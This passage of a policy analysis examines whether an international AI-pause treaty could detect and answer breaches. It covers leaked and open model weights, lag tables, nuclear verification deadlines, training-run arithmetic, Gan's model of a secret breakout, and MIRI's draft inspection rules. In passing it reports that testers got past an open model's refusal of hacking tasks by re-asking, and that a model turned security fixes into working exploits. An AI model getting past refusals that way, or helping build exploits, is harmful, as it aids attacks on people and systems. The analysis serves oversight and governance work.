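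LLaMA was far weaker than current models, so its leak is useful mainly as an example of how quickly a developer can lose control of a model. Meta had chosen who could have LLaMA, but it leaked after about a week.

Copying has stayed easy even though models have grown. The weights of Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, take up 1.5 terabytes, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, and fit on one ordinary hard drive. Downloading them takes about three hours and twenty minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, which many homes and most universities can get. Even a committee that received a complaint on the day of publication would almost immediately be too late to prevent copying.

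A recall can reach only the people and companies whose copies the owner can find. Futurism's *Anthropic Suddenly Cares Intensely About Intellectual Property* reports that Anthropic sent a takedown request covering more than 8,000 copies after it accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Model weights are much larger than source code, but recalling them is similarly difficult. A hosting site can remove a file when a court or copyright owner asks, and a company with a reputation to protect will usually comply. Someone who keeps a copy on a private drive may never receive the request. Users also compress and retrain the models they download, so a filter that looks for the original file will miss the modified versions.

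In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise says that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the ability to monitor users, ban them, repair safeguards or withdraw the model is "lost permanently". AISI also found the remaining safeguards easy to get past. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers could usually overcome the refusal by asking again a few times.

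Chips are still a partial obstacle to using a leaked model. Kimi K3 is easy to store but hard to run, and it is mainly useful to organisations with a lot of hardware, although some developers have reportedly run it on clusters of consumer graphics cards. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the sixteen that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored would hold 1.28 terabytes, slightly too little for K3 as published. A compressed version might fit, and chips with more memory would make it easier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best AI systems within a year or less. A limit on chips may therefore delay wide use of a leaked model, but it doesn't undo the leak.

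Some people want open weights because no one can withdraw them. AISI lists this as a benefit, since an organisation can rely on a model that its supplier cannot alter or discontinue. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* describes reports that government pressure on closed models is driving some developers towards open weights for this reason. An AI agreement that relied on switching off services might also push developers towards the breach that is hardest to undo.

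### Thefts and open releases in 2026

There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights. In the nearest case in 2026, a group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking that Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies. The group got in through an outside vendor's systems and had been using the model since its release, according to Fortune (2026), though reportedly not for cyberattacks. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Fortune, thought thousands of people at those companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Anthropic could end such access by closing accounts because the weights had stayed on its own or its partners' machines, but this would not have stopped the group from using the model if it had taken the weights.

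Open releases give better evidence about published weights because developers announce them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of further testing and work on safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting flaws.

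The release of GLM-5.3 broke no treaty, but it shows when a treaty body would have had to act. For two weeks after Z.ai told the public about the danger, it still held the only complete copies of the model, or at least controlled who had them. An order not to publish could have worked during that time. By late October, Epoch AI had used the model to turn security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Epoch AI's researchers were testing what was possible, but anyone with the weights and similar skills could presumably try the same.

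The release of Kimi K3 left even less time to respond. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot launched the model in mid-July 2026 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. On 22 July, the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026) recorded that the US government had accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling an Anthropic model and using banned Nvidia chips. No court or international body had ruled on the allegation. Moonshot published the weights anyway, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

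The promised release was five days after the date of that record. Under the ozone rules, the Secretariat would have had two weeks just to forward the complaint. If an investigation later proved the American accusation, Moonshot could face penalties, but the weights would still be public.

### Whether a leaked model becomes less important

A leaked model falls behind as AI companies build better ones. How quickly this happens depends on what the leaked model is compared with. One useful measure is how long open models take to match the best closed ones, since this indicates how soon the public would have had a similar model without the leak.

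Epoch AI, AISI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have published estimates. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, an American model released in December 2025, and about as well at hacking as Opus 4.6, another American model, released in February 2026. An online analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 sets of test questions, eight of them private.

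| Source | What it compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, on a model of June 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, on the same model | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
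| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The larger figure for private tests deserves some weight, because developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on public questions. The estimates also differ on whether the gap is shrinking or growing. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from the six to ten months seen during most of 2025, while the online analysis found that the general gap had been growing since January 2025. Open models are probably now between four and ten months behind.

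If thieves had published the best closed model in early 2026, the public would have had it perhaps half a year before getting a similar model legally. That would have been a serious loss for the company and could have mattered a great deal for security, but it would have changed who had such a model only temporarily. A leak would take away what AISI calls "preparation time", the lag in which defenders with access to closed models can fix weaknesses before everyone has the same tools.

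This reply is much weaker under a strict treaty. The lags in the table come from a race in which every company is trying to move ahead. Scher and colleagues want to stop that race, possibly for decades. If the other parties keep their promises, the best lawful models stop improving, and a state with a stolen or secretly trained model keeps its lead for as long as everyone else complies. The lead shrinks only if the others start developing again, which would mean suspending the agreement to answer the breach. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A rival that had dismantled its training programme would presumably need longer.

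Publishing a model, by contrast, gives it to everyone, so the state that published it has no lasting advantage over its rivals. But the model's absolute capability, meaning what it can do regardless of what other models can do, does not decline when a better model appears. If GLM-5.3 can write a working attack for about $1,000 today, it can write the same attack next year. Users may even make it more capable by retraining it or giving it better tools.

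The danger from an absolute capability falls only when its targets become harder to attack. This happens in computer security, where companies repair flaws and open models can help them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a breach, and its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that tools that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts this with the view of a critic, Papadatos, who calls it overstated and points out that criminals can change tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. Epoch AI's Firefox result partly supports Papadatos, because the model learned where to attack from the published repairs.

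The problem may be worse in biology than in software. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that some technologies, including biological weapons, seem much easier to use for harm than to defend against. A software company can send out a repair within days, but a new vaccine usually takes months to develop and longer to produce for everyone. If a published model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, a more capable model six months later would not reduce that risk unless people used it to build defences.

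## Calculating how much time there is to respond

To be fast enough, a procedure has to pass a simple test. Its detection delay (D) and implementation delay (ℓ) must together be shorter than the response window (W):

D + ℓ < W

D and ℓ depend at least partly on the procedure. If the response is meant to stop a training run, W is the time the run takes, which anyone can estimate from the number of chips. If the response is meant to offset the violator's gain, W is the time the violator needs to overtake its rivals, which is much harder to estimate.

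### Deadlines in nuclear arms control

The United States has applied a similar test to its nuclear treaties with Moscow. According to Woolf (2010), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, it has deemed treaties "effectively verifiable" if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. A treaty can meet this standard even if small violations go undetected, because a few hidden missiles would hardly matter between countries with thousands of warheads. A limit on AI training set well below the dangerous level would give inspectors a similar margin.

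The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) quantified the idea. Its inspectors look for nuclear material that a state has diverted from civilian use. They start from the conversion time, which is how long the state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency's 2001 glossary lists these times and goals for detecting a diversion.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
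|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA repeated the conversion times in its 2022 glossary. They are deliberately pessimistic, since they assume the state has already built its secret workshops, tested its methods and made every other part of the weapon. The agency may accept slower detection in a state where it has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear activity.

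Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, found the one-month goal puzzling. A state could finish the parts in ten days, so inspectors could meet the goal and still be too late. Ten days is realistic, since Cochran estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium components for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A month was also too short for diplomacy, because the agency's staff could not write a report and get it through the board to the UN Security Council in that time. In practice, inspections were less frequent than the goals required.

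In terms of the test, the IAEA's method sets D roughly equal to W and leaves nothing for ℓ. An AI agreement that scheduled its inspections by the length of a training run would have the same problem, because inspectors might not find the run until it was finishing.

Negotiators dealing with Iran tried to lengthen W instead. They measured it by breakout time, which is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), Iran's breakout time was about two to three months before an interim deal in 2013. The full agreement of 2015 raised it to about twelve months by limiting the number of centrifuges and the stock of enriched uranium. Supporters described the extra months as a buffer in which other countries could respond. An AI agreement can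 create a similar buffer by limiting the number of chips a state may keep outside monitored sites.

The buffer shrank after the United States left the agreement in 2018 and Iran began expanding its enrichment in 2019. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran would need "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was part of the reason, because enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Public model weights could give a violator of an AI treaty a comparable head start, because it could continue training an existing model instead of starting from nothing.

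Breakout time was useful for bargaining but incomplete. It was calculated for Iran's declared plants, although the US government had judged that Iran was more likely to use secret ones, as the Congressional Research Service points out. It also covered only the time needed to produce the uranium. Former American officials thought that building a weapon from it could take about another year, according to the Arms Control Association, which also stresses that breakout time measures a country's capacity, not its intentions. A finished AI model likewise does no harm until someone uses it, so the time available to respond may be longer than the training run, although putting a model to use probably takes much less time than building a warhead.

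A deadline for detection also assumes that inspectors can get in. By 13 November 2026, Iran had still not let IAEA inspectors return to any of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had also not been inside an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. The agency estimates that Iran holds about 441 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to as much as 60 per cent. Inspectors had been shut out of the bombed sites for seventeen months, although the 2001 goal for detection with such material was one month.

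### How quickly a training run can finish

The length of a training run follows from four numbers:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful training. It stays well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data and for other chips. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. The middle column below is based on this speed and 40 per cent utilisation. The right-hand column is based on 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but about twice as fast, and 50 per cent utilisation.

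| H100 chips | Time for 10^24 FLOP, 16-bit at 40% | Time for 10^24 FLOP, 8-bit at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days |
| 100 | 292 days | 117 days |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years |

The faster assumptions reproduce Scher and colleagues' estimate that sixteen H100s would need about two years. The slower ones are closer to what Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. Meta used about 31 million H100-hours to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or roughly 35 per cent of the chips' 16-bit speed. A treaty's response time should probably be based on the faster column, since engineers keep improving utilisation and newer chips are faster than the H100.

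The limit of 10^24 FLOP is low by current standards. On the slower assumptions, 10,000 H100s could perform the 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP used to train Kimi K2.5 in about 17 days. Scher and colleagues put gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take the same chips about 15 days. The largest training runs use far more compute. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That would take 10,000 H100s four years and 100,000 of them about five months. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used to train their 2026 models, but it is probably more.

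A violator therefore has to trade off speed, the size of the training run and secrecy. It could exceed the treaty limit in three days with 10,000 chips, but training a model to rival the best of 2025 would take either a far larger site or years of computing. The short times in the table apply to the smallest prohibited runs, which are for now the least dangerous.

Before the computation starts, a violator also has to get the chips, house and power them, collect data and carry out smaller trial runs. At the price in the draft agreement, 10,000 H100s would cost more than $300 million. Even the fastest frontier data centre so far took roughly four months to build. Under the draft, keeping more than sixteen H100s outside a monitored site is itself a breach, so inspectors' time to respond starts when the violator assembles the cluster. If they find it during construction, they have months before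 a run could finish. The hardest case is a hidden cluster that already exists when the treaty comes into force.

Pre-training, the main training run, mostly teaches a model to predict text. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and complete long tasks, often by rewarding successful attempts. This later training can add weeks or months in which others might detect the project and stop it before the model is fully useful. However, much of it consists of running the model to generate attempts, which looks similar to ordinary use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focuses on pre-training and accepts that future agreements may also have to cover the later stages. A violator that starts from public weights can skip pre-training.

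At declared sites, inspectors can use the same arithmetic to work out how many unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a prohibited run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for such a run. On the slower assumptions, 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours. A site with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million hours in a 30-day month, so a month's records could hide a run if about a tenth of the hours were unexplained. On the faster assumptions, 4 per cent would be enough. A yearly audit that left 1 per cent of the hours unexplained could still miss a run, because 1 per cent of a year's hours at that site is more than 700,000.

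Several small sites could also share one training run. Under the draft, 63 clusters just small enough to escape monitoring would contain about a thousand H100s. If they could work together without losing efficiency, they would finish in a month instead of the five years one cluster would need alone. In practice, slow connections between sites would slow them down somewhat. A treaty could also lengthen W by limiting how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips, which would make joint training inefficient but still allow the chips to be used to answer users' questions.

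### Gan's model of a secret advance

When a run is too quick or too well hidden for anyone to stop, the remaining response is to offset it. Gan, an economist, has modelled how long that takes. In the model, a leading country and a follower have agreed to pause development of more capable AI, and the follower secretly resumes. The leader can respond by restarting its own programme, but this works only if it does so while it is still ahead.

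#### How long the follower needs to catch up

The follower begins six months behind but needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because its progress slows as the gap closes. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leading country's work. Each month, diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap. At first this provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress, but later there is less to learn from the leader, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research.

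If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the catch-up time has a simple formula:

T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. A six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up imply that u is about 3.9, so diffusion initially contributes almost four times as much as the follower's own research. In the full model, research can speed up as the follower gets more chips and better AI.

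#### Why the window shrinks

During the pause neither country's AI improves, so the gap between them stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles research speed, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that begins later in the pause starts with more chips and therefore catches up sooner. Catching up takes 12 months if the programme begins at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it begins after one year, and 5.74 months if it begins after two.

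A fixed deadline for detection therefore stops working. Suppose the parties agree that finding a violation within a year is soon enough, which is roughly true at the start. If the follower cheats at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, the inspectors have met the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

Gan makes one exception, for a pause that will end on a fixed date, because the leader is exposed only until then. Two countries that agreed to pause for six months at a time could satisfy the test at the start even with slow inspectors, as long as they actually resumed development when each period ended. This would not suit an agreement that aims to stop development for decades.

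#### How much monitoring deters a breach

The model then treats the decision to cheat as a gamble. Monitoring has an intensity, m, which is the average number of findings per month that it would produce if a violation were under way. It is not the number of inspections, since many inspections may find nothing. The chance of a finding within the window is:

1 − e^(−mW)

Gan gives each outcome a value in arbitrary units. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, getting away with a secret advance is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. A country that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6, so after a finding it would rather race than wait, which makes its threat to restart believable.

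With a window of 12 months, 0.032 findings per month give a 32 per cent chance of catching the violator in time. The violator can then expect 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as it gets by complying. With any more monitoring, it can expect less from cheating than from complying. For a window of W months, the monitoring intensity needed is 0.383 ÷ W findings per month, so halving the window doubles the intensity needed.

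#### The most the parties would pay

Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27 units for every finding per month. Restraint is worth only 1.5 units more than an open race, so neither country would accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056, findings per month. Above this participation limit, at least one government would prefer to have no agreement.

The two limits meet when the window is 6.89 months. In a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and after that voluntary cooperation is no longer sustainable in the model.

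Any delay in carrying out the response uses up part of the window. Cooperation ends at month 14.8 with one month of implementation delay and at month 10.9 with two, which is eight months earlier than with no delay. The last column below subtracts 6.89 months from the catch-up time to give the longest implementation delay the agreement can withstand at each point.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time, in months | Findings per month needed to deter, with no delay | Longest delay the agreement can bear |
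|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 5.1 months |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 3.4 months |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.7 months |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 6 days |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | None |

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until at least month 31.8, but if it costs twice as much, cooperation cannot begin. Gan wrote the paper partly to test a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a five-year pause between the United States and China. On the baseline numbers, that pause would lose its support in less than a third of that time.

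### Deterring a breach and preventing one

Monitoring just strong enough to deter a breach would usually fail to catch one in time, since at that threshold in Gan's model a secret advance still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. The threshold can be this low because a violator gains fairly little by cheating rather than showing restraint, and loses much more if caught. The model quantifies the same logic as Ikle (1960), who argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains.

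The 68 per cent matters only if deterrence fails and a government tries to cheat, perhaps because it overestimates its chance of hiding, values AI supremacy more than the model assumes, or has lost control of one of its own companies. The parties can tolerate an occasional successful breach if they can repair the damage, but if the damage is irreversible, they may want a limit on the chance that a breach succeeds.

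Under another formula from Gan, the parties need at least ln(1/β) ÷ W findings per month to keep the chance of an undetected success below β over a window of W months. With β at 5 per cent and a window of 12 months, that is 3.0 ÷ 12, or 0.25 findings per month, which is roughly eight times the deterrence threshold and more than four times the rate the parties would pay for.

| Chance that a secret advance succeeds | Findings per month needed at the start | Average wait for a finding | Findings per month needed after two years |
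|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (enough to deter) | 0.032 | 31 months | 0.067 |
| 51% (the most the parties would pay for at the start) | 0.056 | 18 months | 0.12 |
| 20% | 0.13 | 7 months | 0.28 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 4 months | 0.52 |
| 1% | 0.38 | 2.6 months | 0.80 |

Even if the parties spent everything the agreement was worth to them, at the start of the pause about half of all secret advances would succeed. They could afford the 5 per cent limit only if monitoring cost less than a quarter of the assumed amount. Governments might also pay more if they thought a successful breach would be a catastrophe, since the agreement would then be worth more to them.

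The IAEA has faced a similar choice in planning how much nuclear material to measure. It uses a 90 per cent chance of detection as its high level and 20 per cent as its low one, according to its 2001 glossary. The low level would miss most diversions, but the state would still run some risk of being caught. The IAEA describes deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable" and expects it to increase with the agency's ability to detect. An AI agreement could use both levels, with light checks for ordinary obligations and much more intensive ones at the few sites where an irreversible breach could occur.

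### Putting the ozone procedure into the test

The ozone procedure usually takes 10 to 34 months from breach to decision. A complaint filed just in time for the autumn session could lead to a decision in about four months. The table compares three of these times with the windows calculated above, assuming the response takes effect on the day of the decision.

| Window | Length | Well-timed complaint, 4 months | Ordinary complaint, 10 months | Honest yearly report, 22 months |
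|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run on 10,000 chips | 3 days | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Run on 1,000 chips | 29 days | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Run on 100 chips | 292 days | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Run on 16 chips | 5 years | In time | In time | In time |
| Follower overtakes, breach at the start of a pause | 12 months | In time | In time | Too late |
| Follower overtakes, breach after two years | 5.7 months | In time | Too late | Too late |

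An ordinary complaint about the run on 100 chips would lead to a decision only about two weeks after the run had finished. Under the faster training assumptions, that run takes less than four months, and even the well-timed complaint would lead to a decision too late. The procedure is reliably fast enough only for runs on a few dozen chips.

The complaint procedure does best against the follower's catch-up time, but these results overstate its performance because the table assumes that another state has the evidence for a complaint on the day the violator begins. In Gan's model, a deterrent at the start of the pause produces its first finding after 31 months on average. The time the procedure takes is added to that delay, and the agreement can tolerate at most 5.1 extra months at the start. Only the well-timed complaint fits within this limit. After six months of the pause, neither it nor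 the ordinary complaint fits, and the three months that the ozone rules give a state to reply would use up most of the allowance. By the end of the first year, those three months would exceed it.

A treaty could avoid some of this delay by letting a country respond without waiting for a committee. Gan assumes that the leader does this, restarting as soon as it learns of a truthful, public finding. The committee's calendar then matters only if the treaty forbids a party to restart before the committee decides. Such a rule would protect the parties from false accusations, but in the model every week of waiting counts against the agreement.

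### How far to trust the numbers

Gan gives dates to a tenth of a month, but they are less certain than that. The values of the four outcomes are illustrative, and Gan states that no evidence guides two of the main inputs, the value a country places on survival and the value it places on control. Small changes in the values can move the dates by months. In the baseline, each country expects half of the control after an open race. If the leader could expect 55 per cent, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the last supportable date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60 per cent, it would be month 2.9.

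The model also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. In the baseline, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader. But even if the leader waits the full 36 months of the planned pause before restarting, it reaches the top of the model's capability scale first, because its research is more than seven times as fast as the follower's at the same level. The breach therefore helps the follower only if it can use its temporary lead, for example to disable the leader's computers. This seems possible, but the result depends on it more than on anything else. If all that mattered was who reached the top first, the breach would gain the follower nothing decisive, and the leader could respond slowly.

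The agreement may also be weak at the beginning. In the baseline, an open race is moderately dangerous. In the scenario that supplied many of the model's other numbers, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leader there would rather tolerate a cheating rival than restart the race, so its threat to restart deters nobody. Gan finds that the threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and that cooperation can then be sustained until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, the parties gain so little from the agreement that they stop paying for monitoring almost at once.

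The model assumes that every finding is true, so it leaves out false alarms. Checking for mistakes like Zambia's double-counted refrigerants takes time, which adds to D. If the leader restarted because of a mistaken finding, it would destroy the agreement over a breach that never happened.

Some changes would give the parties more time to respond. If both countries also carried out the same verified safety research, cooperation would last until month 25.5, because the pause would be safer and so worth more to each. The window shrinks only because chips accumulate, so an agreement that slowed chip production should make it shrink more slowly. But Gan finds that if computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would end at month 10.9.

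The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than any of the dates. Gan varied the follower's computing power, the countries' stakes and the size of lead that counts as decisive, and whenever there was a window, it was shorter after two years than at the start. The shrinking follows almost directly from the assumption that chips accumulate while capabilities stay constant.

There is the least time to respond when rivals are nearly equal. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, because it hardly needs to learn from the leader. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the parties would accept. When two countries are at the same level, neither has a lead to protect, and a secret advance puts the violator ahead at once. The agreement can work only if the violator needs a long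 lead before it can do anything decisive. If it needs a six-month lead, cooperation can never be sustained, and if it needs a twelve-month lead, cooperation lasts until month 12.4.

Halving the cost of monitoring would reduce the shortest workable window to 3.45 months, making an agreement possible between countries with equal computing power and a six-month gap. That would leave about four weeks for any procedure at the start of the pause. By Gan's formula for such a follower, this time would shrink to zero after about five months.

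## Setting deadlines for questions, inspections and findings

A treaty body that suspects a breach normally asks the accused state for an explanation, sends inspectors to the site, establishes what happened and then decides whether the state broke the rules. Every step uses up part of the response window, so a fast procedure needs a deadline for each. Three arms control agreements offer deadlines to copy: the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997; the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has a full timetable but has never come into force; and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which capped how long Iran could keep inspectors out of a suspected site.

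The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, has adapted such deadlines to AI. Scher presented the idea as work in progress in an August 2025 talk, and there are two written versions. One, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and is on the book's website. The other is the paper that Scher and colleagues released in November 2025 and published in conference proceedings in July 2026. Both describe their numbers as best guesses.

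The book's draft and the paper's draft give an accused state the same deadlines, but different bodies make the decisions. The book's draft creates an agency whose council decides most matters by majority. Its 15 member states are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. In the paper's draft, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and both must agree. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects which states hold power, and that a smaller council can adapt the agreement more quickly.

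| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test ban | Iran deal | MIRI's drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 10 days | 48 hours | No limit | 5 days |
| Permission to inspect | Automatic, unless three-quarters of the council object within 12 hours | Council decides within 96 hours | Up to 21 days if Iran objects | No limit |
| Access | Up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country | Inspectors reach the country within 6 days of the request | 3 more days | 24 hours |
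| Inspection | 84 hours | 60 days, or 130 if extended | No limit | No limit |
| First report | 72 hours after inspectors return | 25 days after approval | No limit | No limit |
| Finding of a breach | No limit | No limit | 30 to 45 days, if a party starts a formal dispute | No limit |

### Asking for an explanation

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* requires a state to answer within 10 days when another state asks about its compliance. If the question goes through the Executive Council, forwarding it and returning the answer can each add a day. A state that finds the answer inadequate can ask again, and the council may have a group of experts look into it, with no deadline for their report. After 60 days without a resolution, or sooner if the matter seems urgent, the state can request a special session of all the parties.

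MIRI's drafts require the accused state to acknowledge a question within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the chemical treaty allows. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attributes the shorter limit to "how quickly digital developments can propagate" and adds that even five days may turn out to be too long. The test ban, written three decades earlier, allows only 48 hours for an answer.

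A state's records determine whether it can give a useful answer in five days. Zambia needed more than four months to check its refrigerant figures against customs data. A data centre's computers can log their work automatically, so an AI treaty could list the logs that each site must keep ready. The state would then only have to hand them over. Without such a rule, states given a shorter deadline would probably just issue denials sooner.

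Neither draft penalizes a state for not answering. The state that asked can take the matter to the council, as it could after an unsatisfactory answer. North Korea left the ozone Committee's questions unanswered for years. An AI treaty could avoid this by making a missed deadline sufficient grounds for an inspection.

Asking questions also warns the violator. Five days is more than enough time to copy a finished model and move the copy elsewhere, or to complete the smallest prohibited training run, which would take 10,000 H100s three days. The chemical treaty lets a state request an inspection without asking any questions first. MIRI's drafts also seem to allow this, because a state may request an inspection whenever it has credible information about dangerous AI activities.

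### Getting inspectors into the site

A challenge inspection under the chemical treaty goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all the council's members agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in this decision, and the council's discussions may not delay the inspectors.

MIRI reversed this default. In the book's draft, a majority of the council (eight of 15 members) must approve each inspection, and the vote has no deadline. The council needs ten members for a quorum, so six could prevent a decision by staying away. The draft does not bar the accused state from voting. When the council considers changes to technical rules, however, the draft has it seek consensus for 24 hours and then vote. Extending that rule to inspections would supply the missing deadline.

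The paper's draft treaty is weaker here because both the United States and China must agree to an inspection, so either could veto one on its own territory. The test ban treaty falls in between. At least 30 of its council's 51 members must vote for an inspection, but the council has to decide within 96 hours.

Once the council has approved an inspection, both of MIRI's drafts give the state 24 hours to open the site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the process can take five days, including notice. According to the convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands, then has up to 36 hours to take the team to the site, and can spend another 72 hours negotiating the site's boundary.

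The two treaties also differ on what inspectors can do while they wait outside. The chemical treaty has the host record the vehicles that leave, and later lets inspectors check some of them, but not people or their private cars. This makes sense for drums of chemicals, but the weights of Kimi K3 would fit on a single hard drive, which an engineer could carry out in a coat pocket. MIRI's drafts allow officials to search people and vehicles leaving the site. Searches would miss a copy sent over a network, so inspectors would also need a record of data traffic.

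MIRI's drafts could also cause delay because they require both the accuser and the accused to approve the inspectors. The treaty's staff would keep lists of approved people, but the drafts, unlike the test ban treaty, don't forbid late objections. FAS's *On-Site Inspections* explains that the test ban's protocol gives states 30 days to reject names after they first receive the list. Once a state has been told of an inspection, it can no longer remove anyone from the team, and it must issue visas within 48 hours of an application or on the team's arrival. With only 24 hours to reach an AI site, inspectors would need their visas in advance.

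Each state would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, or about one every 18 days. The limit protects states from harassment, but a violator might use up the allowance by making innocent sites look suspicious. The council can change the limit by majority vote in the book's draft. The paper's draft requires consensus, so the suspected superpower could block an increase.

#### Twenty-four days in Iran

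The Iran deal set deadlines for a state that was likely to object. If Iran refused a request from the IAEA, the two had 14 days to agree on terms. A Joint Commission of the deal's members then had seven days to consider the dispute, according to NIAC, an Iranian-American organisation that backed the deal. Iran had three more days to carry out what the commission advised, for a total of 24 days. The Carnegie Endowment also reported this 24-day limit. The commission's rules, published by EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, called for it to meet within three days of a request in such cases.

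One clear advantage of this procedure over the paper's draft was that the accused had no veto. NIAC pointed out that the United States and the Europeans held five of the commission's eight votes, enough to overrule Iran, Russia and China together.

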